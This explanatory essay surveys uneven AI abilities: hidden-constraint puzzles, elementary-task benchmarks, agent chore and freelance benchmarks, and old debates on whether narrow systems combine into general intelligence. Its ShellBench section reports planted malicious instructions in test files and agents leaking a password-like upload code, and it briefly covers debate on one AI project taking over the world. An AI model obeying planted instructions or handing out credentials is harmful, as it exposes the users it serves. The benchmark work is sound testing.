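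### Is the constraint represented inside the model?

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, three of the same researchers (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) trained a linear probe to tell whether a question had a hidden constraint. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a network at one layer. On scenarios not used in its training, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B.

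Something in the network therefore differs between the two kinds of question, but that difference may not represent the constraint. Questions about washing a car use different words from questions about buying a gift card, and the probe may be detecting the wording. Even if the probe does detect the constraint, the model may not use that information to choose its answer.

The researchers' other experiment, activation patching, addresses this. They ran the model on a question that stated the constraint, saved its internal numbers at one layer, and copied them into the model while it processed the version that left the constraint out. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the score by 6.4 towards the right answer, on the same kind of scale as the walk-or-drive scores. The score moved by less than 1 when the constraint did not apply, so the copied numbers did not simply push the model towards the cautious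 option in general. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch had almost no effect.

The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings. The Qwen3-14B results support the idea that a usable representation of the constraint would fix the answer if it reached the right place. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the later layers may not be using information that is already there, or the decision may depend on another part of the network.

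### Do the newest models still fail?

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions like the car wash one, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model has to say whether to walk or sail there. In another, someone whose internet connection is down is deciding whether to google the solution or phone the provider.

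The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3%, and GPT-4o got 39.7%. Questions about objects that have to be in a particular place were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%, although there were only five of them. Extended thinking raised overall scores by about three percentage points. Tang had no human baseline, so we can't tell whether the three questions that every model always got wrong exposed a weakness in the models or were bad questions.

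Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models with a different kind of trap. Their 1,145 requests are impossible to carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not go ahead with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, and the weakest model scored 8.8%. The models did worse on requests with more irrelevant numbers.

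As with SimpleBench, these scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model got wrong. But they do show that a model can notice a problem and still not act on it. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, mentioned the problem but did the task anyway on 44% of the requests, and mentioned it and refused on only 27%. This may reflect obedience more than a lack of common sense.

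These studies tested models from the middle of 2026 or earlier, and none included Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still make such mistakes. Those models would probably do better, since they score about as well as people on SimpleBench, which also has hidden constraints. The original car wash question would not be a reliable test, because it may be in their training data. A fair test would need new questions, each written in two versions, one with the constraint and one without.

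### When everyday reasoning differs from textbook logic

Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it better at everyday reasoning. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, wrote 200 short arguments in ten patterns and asked models whether each conclusion followed. Some of the patterns are acceptable in everyday life but not in standard textbook logic, or the other way round:

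| Argument | Textbook logic | Everyday reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is raining, and rain makes the ground wet, so the ground is wet. | Valid | Acceptable |
| Two plus two isn't five, so if two plus two is five, there is a blue car outside. | Valid | Not acceptable |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake. | Not valid | Acceptable |
| It is raining, so it is raining and cold. | Not valid | Not acceptable |

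The argument about the blue car is valid because textbook logic treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. Most people reject the argument because arithmetic has nothing to do with what is parked outside.

The researchers tested four reasoning models, including the two GPT-OSS models, and three models without reasoning training. When the two standards agreed, the reasoning models were almost perfect. When they disagreed, the reasoning models often followed the textbook, and on arguments like the one about the blue car they almost never gave the everyday answer. Models without reasoning training often did better than the reasoning models when prompted to think step by step, even when both had started from the same base model. This suggests that the reasoning training caused the errors, perhaps because so much of it consists of mathematics and science.

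Telling the models to answer the way people naturally do helped only partly. When the natural answer conflicted with formal logic, the GPT-OSS models still gave the logical answer about as often as the natural one. When told to use strict formal logic, most models did so nearly every time.

Some of these answers may not be mistakes. The question was whether one statement "follows" from another, and a student who had just taken a logic course might also call the blue car argument valid. The researchers have not yet checked their everyday answers against many people's judgements. The models' failure to switch standards when told to is more troubling, because the instruction removed most of the ambiguity. But the study tested fairly small open models, so it does not show that leading models have the same problem.

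### A model that cannot solve the easiest puzzle

Training can produce uneven skill even in a model that has learned only one thing. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Without any English in its training data, the model learned to predict the next symbol in a million solutions from a conventional program. Each solution was a random starting board followed by a list of moves.

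The trained model solved 99.9% of random boards that weren't in its training data. It could not have done this by memorising solutions, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards. Then Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from solved. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

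This happens because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training examples would probably not include any. The model had no practice with easy starting boards, and its training never penalised bad moves on them.

Yet every solution in the training data passed through a board that was one move from the end. The model made that last move correctly in nearly every game when it had reached the board through a long series of moves. But it failed when the same board appeared at the start, so its skill depended on the circumstances in which it had learned it.

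Something similar may have happened with the car wash. In most writing about whether to walk or drive, a short distance is a good reason to walk, and people rarely write that a car has to be present to be washed. But a large language model has seen far more varied data than Bhatia's model, so his experiment shows how such a gap can arise but doesn't establish that this one arose in the same way. Adding easy boards to the training data would be an obvious way to fix his model, but it's much harder to list the everyday situations that a general-purpose model has missed.

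### Missing concepts or lapses?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has written about jagged intelligence, thinks AI works very differently from human minds. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she calls it a form of "alien intelligence" and wants researchers to study it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the right answers with his hoof by responding to his questioners' small unconscious movements, and he failed when they didn't know the answer.

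In 2021 Mitchell wrote that no AI system was close to forming abstractions and analogies as people do. In the car wash case, this suggests that a model can learn which words go with washing a car without having the concept. Someone with the concept would see at once that the car has to be there, just as a dog has to be at the groomer's or a boat at the repair dock. On this reading, Sonar resembles Clever Hans, because its one right answer had nothing to do with where the car was.

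The other reading depends on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky made in the 1960s between competence, what somebody knows, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. People often fail to use what they know. If you ask them how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most say two, although they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and they don't take it as evidence that people lack the concept of Noah.

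People also get the car wash question wrong. Wunderlich reports that when another company put Opper's question to 10,000 people, only 71.5% chose driving. Many of the others were probably not paying much attention. A careless answer tells us little about what a person knows, and the same may be true of a model's first answer.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong 20 times out of 20, which looks more like a fixed habit than a lapse. But people also fall for the Moses illusion very regularly, so a high error rate doesn't rule out knowledge. The response to a hint matters more. KataGo could not use one, but Sonnet 4.5 nearly always could, much as people correct themselves when someone mentions Noah.

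Part of the disagreement is about the word "concept". If having a concept includes using it without a reminder, then a model that needs a reminder has at best an incomplete concept. If it only means being able to reason correctly once the subject comes up, many of these models have it. But the two readings also make different predictions:

| Test | If the concept is missing | If it is a lapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
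| Ask "Are you sure?", with no hint about the car | The model mostly repeats its answer or changes it at random | The model mostly corrects itself, and keeps its right answers |
| Change one word so that the constraint no longer applies | The answer often stays the same | The answer usually changes |
| Ask about a boat, a piano or a dog instead of a car | Success depends on how familiar the example is | Success is similar for all of them |
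| Train the model on car washes only | It improves mainly on car washes | It improves on the other examples too |

The evidence is mixed on whether the cause is a lapse or a missing concept. Jo's four steps contained no facts about cars but raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 0% to 85%, which suggests a lapse, unless the steps just made the model recommend driving more often. The paired questions also suggest a lapse in the best models, whose answers changed at nearly the same rate as people's when the constraint was removed. The evidence for a lapse is weaker in Llama 4 Scout, which often gave the same answer with or without the constraint. The low scores on tyres, boats and rental cars fit a missing concept better, particularly since the same models did well on other kinds of constraint.

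Wu and colleagues' study does not show that models know the facts they fail to mention. When the researchers asked four models about the impossible requests again, more plainly, the models usually identified the problem, and did so in over 90% of cases when the question was simply about the relevant fact. But the researchers retested only requests where the model had already mentioned the problem in its first answer. They would also need to test the requests where the first answer did not mention it.

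## How reliable are the strongest models on elementary tasks?

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, the test of elementary questions on which the best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Most benchmarks report a figure like that and stop. The makers of this one also wanted to know whether a model that can answer an easy question does so every time, including when the wording or the picture changes slightly. (The name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions for experts.)

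### Coffee mugs and neon signs

One published question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Kelly and colleagues report that several models from more than one company got these questions wrong.

The researchers took AI mistakes that people had shared widely on X and Reddit and identified the skills the questions required. They then wrote new questions, each meant to test a single skill. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, people could answer it without special knowledge, and a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd.

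The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The variations make it harder for a model to pass only because a question happens to be phrased a certain way. Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code.

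### Sixteen right answers

The exam's main score is family pass^4. Pass^k requires success in all k attempts, unlike pass@k, which requires only one success. Each family has four prompts, and the model must answer each one correctly in all four attempts, so it needs 16 correct answers per family. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also describes the requirement as 16 correct answers in a row.

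This matters for interpreting the results. At 97% accuracy, independent errors would give

0.97^4 ≈ 0.89 for four answers

0.97^16 ≈ 0.61 for 16 answers

The top five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They did far better than we would expect from the second figure, which is the right comparison. Their average is close to the first figure only by coincidence.

They did better because their mistakes cluster. When questions differ in difficulty, a model's accuracy p varies between them. Its pass^k is then the average of p^k over the questions, which can be very different from the average accuracy raised to the power k. Here are three imaginary models that all have an accuracy of about 97%, followed by the real ones:

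| | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right 97% of the time on every question | almost 100% | 61% |
| Always right on 97% of families, always wrong on 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Always right on 86% of families, right 79% of the time on the rest | almost 100% | 86% |
| Average of the top five models | 100% | 85.8% |

The third imaginary model matches the real results almost exactly. Other patterns would fit too, but all of them would include many families that the model almost always gets right and a smaller number on which it is inconsistent.

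GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, has errors that cluster in the same way. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly. If its errors were independent, it would have scored about 70% on family pass^4, but it scored 92.4%. The remaining 7.6% is equivalent to about ten of the 136 families.

Weaker models had a much larger gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. The model with the lowest family pass^4 scored 18.6%, although it solved 98.5% or more of the families at least once. A test that counted one success in four attempts as a pass would hardly have distinguished it from Astra.

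Some of what looks like inconsistency in the best models may be lucky guessing on tasks they lack the skill for, so their 100% on family pass@4 doesn't establish that they have every skill in the exam. A model that can't tell whether a picture contains four mugs or five, and picks one of the two at random, has a 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%, chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains why a small error rate matters for agents. If a single mistake ruined a 23-step job, an agent with 97% accuracy on each step and independent errors would fail slightly more often than it succeeded. Real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and go back, which the exam gave models no chance to do. The clustering of errors also changes the calculation, since many jobs would contain no troublesome steps and a few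 would contain several.

### Most of the mistakes were about pictures

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Visual errors were so common partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. But prompts with an image also drew nearly twice as many wrong answers, on average, as prompts with text alone.

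Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. A likely explanation is that a model can reread a written question word by word, but when it reasons about a picture it relies on what its network detected in the image. If the network detected two overlapping mugs as one, more reasoning won't separate them. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the other leading models are much more capable than the image classifiers in the September study of shape recognition, but vision seems to be a weak point for them too.

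This also limits how well the exam measures common sense. Only four of the 136 families are classed as common-sense and physical reasoning, which includes gravity and knowing that objects still exist when out of sight. Two more are about cause and effect. A model could get all six families wrong and still score over 95%, so the overall score mainly measures looking carefully and following instructions.

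At least one recent model had already got each original question wrong, so the questions are not a random sample of easy ones. A person who asks a chatbot ordinary questions about cooking or train tickets should therefore see a smaller share of mistakes than models made on the exam. This selection makes the exam useful for finding weaknesses, and DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private, so developers can't simply train on them.

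### People made more mistakes on a single attempt

Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, well below the 96% to 98% of the best models. For an original question to be in the final set, at least three of its four raters had to answer it correctly. If the 90.8% refers to those questions, all four raters were right on about 63% of them, and exactly one rater was wrong on each of the others.

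If anything, the comparison favours people, because the researchers removed questions that two or more raters missed and chose questions because models had missed them. The best models still scored higher than people. It would therefore be wrong to describe the exam as one that anyone can do perfectly and AI cannot.

Nobody has reported how people would do on the 16-answer measure. A person with 90.8% accuracy and independent errors would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time, but human errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who has counted the mugs correctly will probably do so again, while someone who rushed the first time could take more care. Paying people to answer the same four questions four times each, on different days, would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

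### Clocks and flat-pack furniture

Reading a clock with hands is an elementary visual task that models are well known for doing badly. In Alek Safar's *ClockBench*, published in September 2025, people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly and the best model read 13.3%. Models that read the time correctly could usually add hours to it or convert it to another time zone, so the difficulty was in seeing where the hands were. By spring 2026, when Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* came out, the best model read clocks correctly about half the time.

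Models may misread watches partly because of the photographs they are trained on. Advertisements nearly always show watches set to about ten past ten, so a model that learns from them can learn to recognise a watch without getting much practice at reading the time.

The spring figure predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 and is probably out of date, because models have improved quickly at other tasks that depend on fine visual detail. One such task is finding the assembly mistake in a photograph of IKEA furniture. The best model got 28% right in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra got about 80%, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). The model was still too slow to guide someone while they were building the furniture.

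### Does practice help?

A person who is bad at something can usually get better by doing it repeatedly. Epoch AI uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, to test whether models can do this too. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and because players mostly use cards, so poor vision matters little.

In the current version, a model plays the first five days of the game's story ten times. The first eight games are for practice, and its score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21, in the better of the last two. The model's weights don't change while it plays, so it can keep what it learns only in its notes or in the summary it carries forward when the record of the game gets too long.

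Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, published on 1 July 2026, reported poor first results, with scores that stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 games. Much of the trouble came from a rule about fatigue. A player's deck serves as health, resources and remaining time, and attacks remove cards from it. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and got about 15 rounds a day. Someone playing at random would lose 3.5 and get about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight, because they chased objectives without first dealing with the creatures attacking them.

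The models also tried few different decks during practice, when a bad result carried no penalty. With an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions later helped more.

Within three months the headline was out of date. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a results page that Epoch AI keeps current, reports that since GPT-6 Astra leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. The human comparison is rough because it is based on 13 people whom the benchmark's creators recruited through their own networks. But the participants were paid for up to 60 hours each and had the same information as the models.

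Astra's first high scores relied heavily on one card that lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The best human player had used it too. Epoch AI decided that the card made the game a worse test of learning and banned it. Astra's published score comes from games without the card.

A high score could also mean a model was good from the start. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares a model's score after ten games with its score when it gets only two and has to do its best immediately. In July, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained between two and three.

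This is a real but modest improvement through practice. Outside auditors found in July that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. They also argued that the test's set-up held the models back, for instance by condensing the record of a game without warning them. Epoch AI kept that feature because it considers coping with it part of the skill. The scores are therefore a fair guide to how well models learn from experience when they have simple note-taking software, but probably underestimate what they could do with better tools.

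### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Moravec's paradox suggests that housework will be harder for machines than card games, and so far it has been. The *AI Index Report 2026* put the success rate of robots on household tasks at about 12%.

Factories can keep every object in a known place, but each home has different cupboards, lighting and clutter. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The robot could put dishes in a sink or clothes in a laundry basket, and do multi-step jobs such as tidying a bedroom. It did not always succeed, and the company described it as far from perfect. These results show that some skill carries over to a new home, but they are more than a year old, so they don't show how reliable the best robots are now.

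### Ordinary chores on a computer

Many everyday chores don't require a physical body. On the same day as Humanity's First Exam, the OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench, a set of 100 tasks based on more than ten million requests to AI agents. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, the agents are given emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs, with only a short request. The tasks include sorting expenses and booking venues. Some of the files are out of date, and some contain malicious instructions that the testers planted.

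*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports 53,100 attempts by 12 models in five harnesses. GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of its attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 61.4% at about a sixth of the cost. The choice of harness made little difference, with average scores ranging from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, the foundation's own product.

The marking accounts for much of the gap between a 62.5% success rate on chores and 97% on elementary questions. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 90 of the tasks have 721 criteria between them, about eight each, and that an attempt counts only if it meets every one. An agent that met each criterion 94% of the time, independently, would complete about 0.94^8, or 61%, of its tasks.

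Just over half of the failures were omissions. When asked to arrange a dinner party, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts met all the requirements. The most common reason for failing was that the agent had not included the files that supported its budget and timing. Like the hidden constraints in the car wash question, such requirements depend on what the person is trying to achieve. A host who has to justify the bill to an employer would be annoyed by the missing files, but someone having friends over might never notice.

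Other failures would bother almost anyone. Agents did not properly account for a child's school pickup in 79.5% of attempts at one task, and they recommended duplicate or incorrect invoice payments in 40.3% of attempts at another. Of the 26,151 attempts that passed every check unrelated to safety, about one in ten failed a safety check. In one task, an agent could complete the paperwork for a laptop correctly and still pass on a password-like code for uploading files to a bank.

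GPT-6 Astra tried each chore three times. It succeeded at least once on 75.1% of them and every time on 48.8%, whereas independent attempts with a 62.5% chance of success would have given about 95% and 24%. So Astra could do roughly half the chores dependably, a quarter some of the time, and the remaining quarter not at all in three tries. The best models had no such group of complete failures on the elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam. Unreliability is therefore only part of the problem with chores, and running the agent again would often not help.

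### Paid freelance projects

The fastest improvement has been on work that looks much harder than these elementary tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real projects that freelancers were paid to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

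On most projects, then, a client who cared only about quality would still have done better to hire the freelancer. But the standard is a professional's finished work, and a result that falls short of it may still be usable after some correction.

Fable 5.2 got all 16 answers right on only 73.7% of the families of elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam, which put it outside the top five models. A model can evidently be among the best at long professional projects without being among the best at elementary tasks such as counting mugs. On a project, it has time to check its work and fix mistakes, and a small error in one part of an animation may not matter, whereas a miscount makes the answer wrong.

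### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. There is good reason to expect this gap, because developers train reasoning models partly by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. In mathematics and programming, developers can do this millions of times because software can often check a proof or run a test. Software cannot so easily judge whether a building design suits the client or an email has the right tone.

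Mathematics supports their view. In November 2026, when Astra was still missing some elementary questions, mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The results on chores and freelance work include no comparable achievement.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is the best evidence against the claim, since it came on projects whose quality people have to judge. It does not refute the claim, because a gap can grow while both sides improve, but it makes it hard to argue that open-ended work has stalled for lack of automatic checking. Kapoor and his colleagues could reply that freelance projects are only moderately open-ended, because the client provides a brief and the judges can compare the agent's work with a professional's. Deciding which project was worth commissioning would be a more demanding test.

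The distinction also fails to explain the mistakes on elementary tasks. A count of the mugs without steam is as easy to check as an answer in mathematics, and a simple program could draw a million clocks and label each with the correct time. If automatic checking were all that mattered, models should have learned to count objects and read clocks long ago. Developers may have put less effort into such tasks than into programming, which their customers pay for. If so, many of these gaps could close quickly once developers train for them, but models might still be unreliable on elementary tasks that nobody thought to include in training.

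## What did people mean when they said narrow systems would merge?

In 2010 the technology writer Aaron Saenz compared narrow AIs to the amino acids in the early Earth's oceans. Amino acids are fairly simple molecules that make up proteins, which all known life needs. The comparison suggests that chess engines and image classifiers could be the raw material for something far more capable, even though none of them resembles it.

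The comparison doesn't explain how narrow systems would merge. Molecules in water constantly bump into each other, and some of them react, but programs don't do this on their own. Somebody has to connect them, or train one network to do all their tasks.

Suppose a woman photographs a chessboard in the middle of a game and asks who is winning. Developers could build a system to answer her in three ways:

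- Joined specialists: one program recognises the pieces, a chess engine evaluates the position, and another program turns the result into a sentence.
- Shared training: developers train one network on photographs, chess games and English, and it answers without help.
- A general-purpose model that calls specialists: a language model reads the board from the photograph, sends the position to a chess engine and explains the result.

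All three systems might give the same answer, but each design comes with a different prediction. Suppose she then asks whether she should let her daughter win. None of the joined specialists covers that question, so somebody would have to add another one. The prediction for this design is that few such gaps would remain once there were enough specialists. For shared training, the prediction is that what the network learned from one task will help with others, perhaps including tasks it never practised. In the third design, the language model could already discuss the question about her daughter before anyone gave it a chess engine. The engine makes the model better at chess, but the model's breadth did not come from merging narrow systems. An agent that uses 20 specialised tools is therefore weak evidence that narrow systems can merge into a general one.

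### Minsky's mindless parts

Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at MIT, gave the best-known account of how simple parts could make up a mind. In his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he called these parts agents, though they are much simpler than today's AI agents. Each does one small job that requires no thought. For example, an agent called Builder makes towers out of children's blocks. It uses Add to put another block on the tower. Add uses Find, Get and Put, which rely on still simpler agents that see, grasp and move. The grasping agent contains nothing about towers, so it could also help to pick up a cup.

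The idea came partly from a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert began working on in the 1960s. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, Minsky recalls that each researcher first tried to develop one method of seeing. One method might look for the edges of an object and piece them together. But some edges were hidden or too faint, and others were part of a decoration on the object. Minsky concluded that no single method was good enough, so the robot needed a way to combine several.

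He also wrote that it was still "almost impossible to get any two different AI programs to cooperate", and that his book was an attempt to solve this problem. He was much less optimistic about existing programs than Saenz's comparison suggests. His view is closest to joined specialists, but his parts were far smaller than a chess engine, and he imagined them as parts of one mind from the start. How the parts are connected also matters a great deal, because if Grasp ran before Move, the hand would close on empty air.

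### Hanson and Yudkowsky: content or architecture?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Much of the debate was about what makes a system intelligent. In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson (2008) distinguished a system's content, meaning its small modular features, from its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular ones. In a language program, the fact that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen would be content, and how the program learns and uses such facts would be part of its architecture.

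Hanson thought content mattered more. In another post, *Shared AI Wins*, he called it "pure fantasy" that someone could create human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He argued that cells, ecosystems and economies need a great deal of good content as well as good structure. This was also why he defended Cyc, the project to write everyday knowledge down by hand. He expected developers to adopt common standards and share their improvements, so that AI as a whole might advance quickly without one project getting far ahead.

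Hanson's prediction is closest to the joined-specialists version, but he mainly described developers pooling knowledge and tools, not finished programs merging.

One of Yudkowsky's objections was that it would be hard to transfer what one AI system had learned to another with a different design. If two systems each formed their own concept of an apple, those concepts would in effect be in different languages. A developer would usually find it easier to make a new system learn about apples from scratch than to import the concept from another one.

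Yudkowsky also doubted that Cyc contained real knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before, but he thought almost nothing in Cyc would survive apart from some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that the test was unfair, because a person whose words all turned into random symbols could no longer hold a conversation either.

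Yudkowsky's general view was that intelligence is the ability to learn many things rather than knowledge of many things. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. He also observed that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, although a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's. This comparison is particularly awkward for anyone who hopes to build a general system by adding parts together.

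Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, argued that humans got ahead of chimpanzees because they could accumulate insights through culture and use language to pass them on precisely. This explanation does not require humans to have a superior brain architecture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but not enough to get the same benefit. If Hanson is right, four chimpanzees fall short because they can't tell each other much, and joined specialists might achieve a lot together if they had a good way to share what they learned.

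Hanson also doubted that there were enough deep insights left for one project to take over the world. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. He thought even this would be far too little, and he saw no evidence that so many powerful insights remained. He argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. His example from AI was Watson, which won at *Jeopardy!* by combining many different methods.

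Language models have since given both Hanson and Yudkowsky some support. They learn from huge amounts of data with a fairly simple method, which is close to what Hanson had called a fantasy. But the data is mostly human writing, which fits Hanson's claim to Yudkowsky that an AI would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky was right to put so much weight on the ability to learn. But he wanted researchers to understand intelligence before they built it, and the companies that built language models went ahead without that understanding. He also said that he was emphatically not using neural networks, which is what language models are.

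His apple argument also looks weaker now. In 2008 he could point out that developers had no standard stock of learned content to plug into a new system. Today they can download a trained network and adapt it, which gives them everything it has learned about apples. He was right that moving a single concept between networks with different designs is hard, but developers avoid that problem by copying the whole network. Separate models can also exchange information in English, so developers don't have to design a common language for them.

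Sharing is only useful if the systems have learned different things. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of the debate, suggests that developers gain little by joining two language models because both learned from nearly the same text. Connecting a language model to a system for images or video makes more sense.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still said that the key to intelligence was having many tools that are not fully general. He also thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate now looks much too long, but it is separate from his claim about tools, since a large collection of tools could grow slowly or quickly.

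### Goertzel's networks and Drexler's services

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", proposed networks in which separate AI programs cooperate. In 2017 he launched SingularityNET, an online marketplace meant to let AI programs from different developers buy services from each other. A program that summarises documents could pay another to translate them first. This is a pure case of the joined-specialists version, because the developers may never have spoken to each other. A marketplace can help the summariser find and pay for a translation, but it doesn't ensure that the summariser can use it, so Minsky's problem of getting programs to cooperate remains.

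The most detailed version is in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, called his model Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, general ability belongs to a large and growing collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. A complex service can combine simpler ones, and some services coordinate others.

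The collection of services would still have gaps, so Drexler included the service of developing new services. Suppose a museum wants to sort photographs of its beetles and no existing service can do it. One service interprets the request and asks the museum to clarify what it wants. Others suggest a design, then build and test a beetle classifier. After the museum starts using it, another service monitors the results and collects complaints for the next version. The classifier only sorts beetles, but adding it gives the collection of services a new ability.

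Drexler argued that AI would increasingly automate AI development. If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can take over those of AI researchers too. Progress could therefore speed up without any single system rewriting itself.

Drexler's model needs no single general agent. Many writers had imagined advanced AI as one mind that pursues its own goals, but Drexler thought such an agent would add risk and little value that services could not provide. Unlike a general-purpose AI system that calls specialists, the coordinating service in his model doesn't have to be general. It could be as limited as a program that sends beetle photographs to one service and contracts to another.

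One difficulty with Drexler's model is that some of its services would have to be very broad. A service that interprets requests has to handle anything people might ask for, including conditions they forget to mention. For example, it would have to infer that someone who wants a car washed needs to bring the car. That service would still need common sense, so the model would have moved the problem there without solving it.

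Drexler's answer would be that a system can have broad knowledge and still do only one job. In his example, a good translator might need to know about history, chemistry and psychology, but a translation program can use all of that just to turn one text into another. This is a good answer to the worry that broad knowledge requires an agent with broad goals, but it doesn't explain where the knowledge comes from. Joining a beetle classifier to a chess engine won't produce it. At least one of the services would have to learn it some other way, such as by training on an enormous range of text, as Drexler expected developers to do for translation.

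Shared training is a separate idea, because neither Minsky's parts nor Drexler's services depend on it. Most of its supporters trained networks on several tasks and hoped that learning each task would improve performance on the others.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to all these predictions. He argued that a new AI system need not be a step towards general intelligence, even though people often describe it as a first one. He called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He illustrated it with a comparison from his brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is slightly closer to the moon, but it can't get there by climbing taller trees.

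Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) argued against the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Its examples were Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3. People had called each one a first step or a step towards something much greater. Dreyfus had noted that the unexpected obstacle was always common sense, and Mitchell agreed that it remained one. She also pointed out that machines often could not apply what they had learned to new situations.

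If narrow and general intelligence don't lie on a continuum, how well a chess engine plays doesn't show how close it is to general intelligence. Combining specialised systems doesn't avoid this problem. Deep Blue, Watson and an image classifier may each be impressive, but if none of them can work out how a child feels about losing, connecting them won't add that ability.

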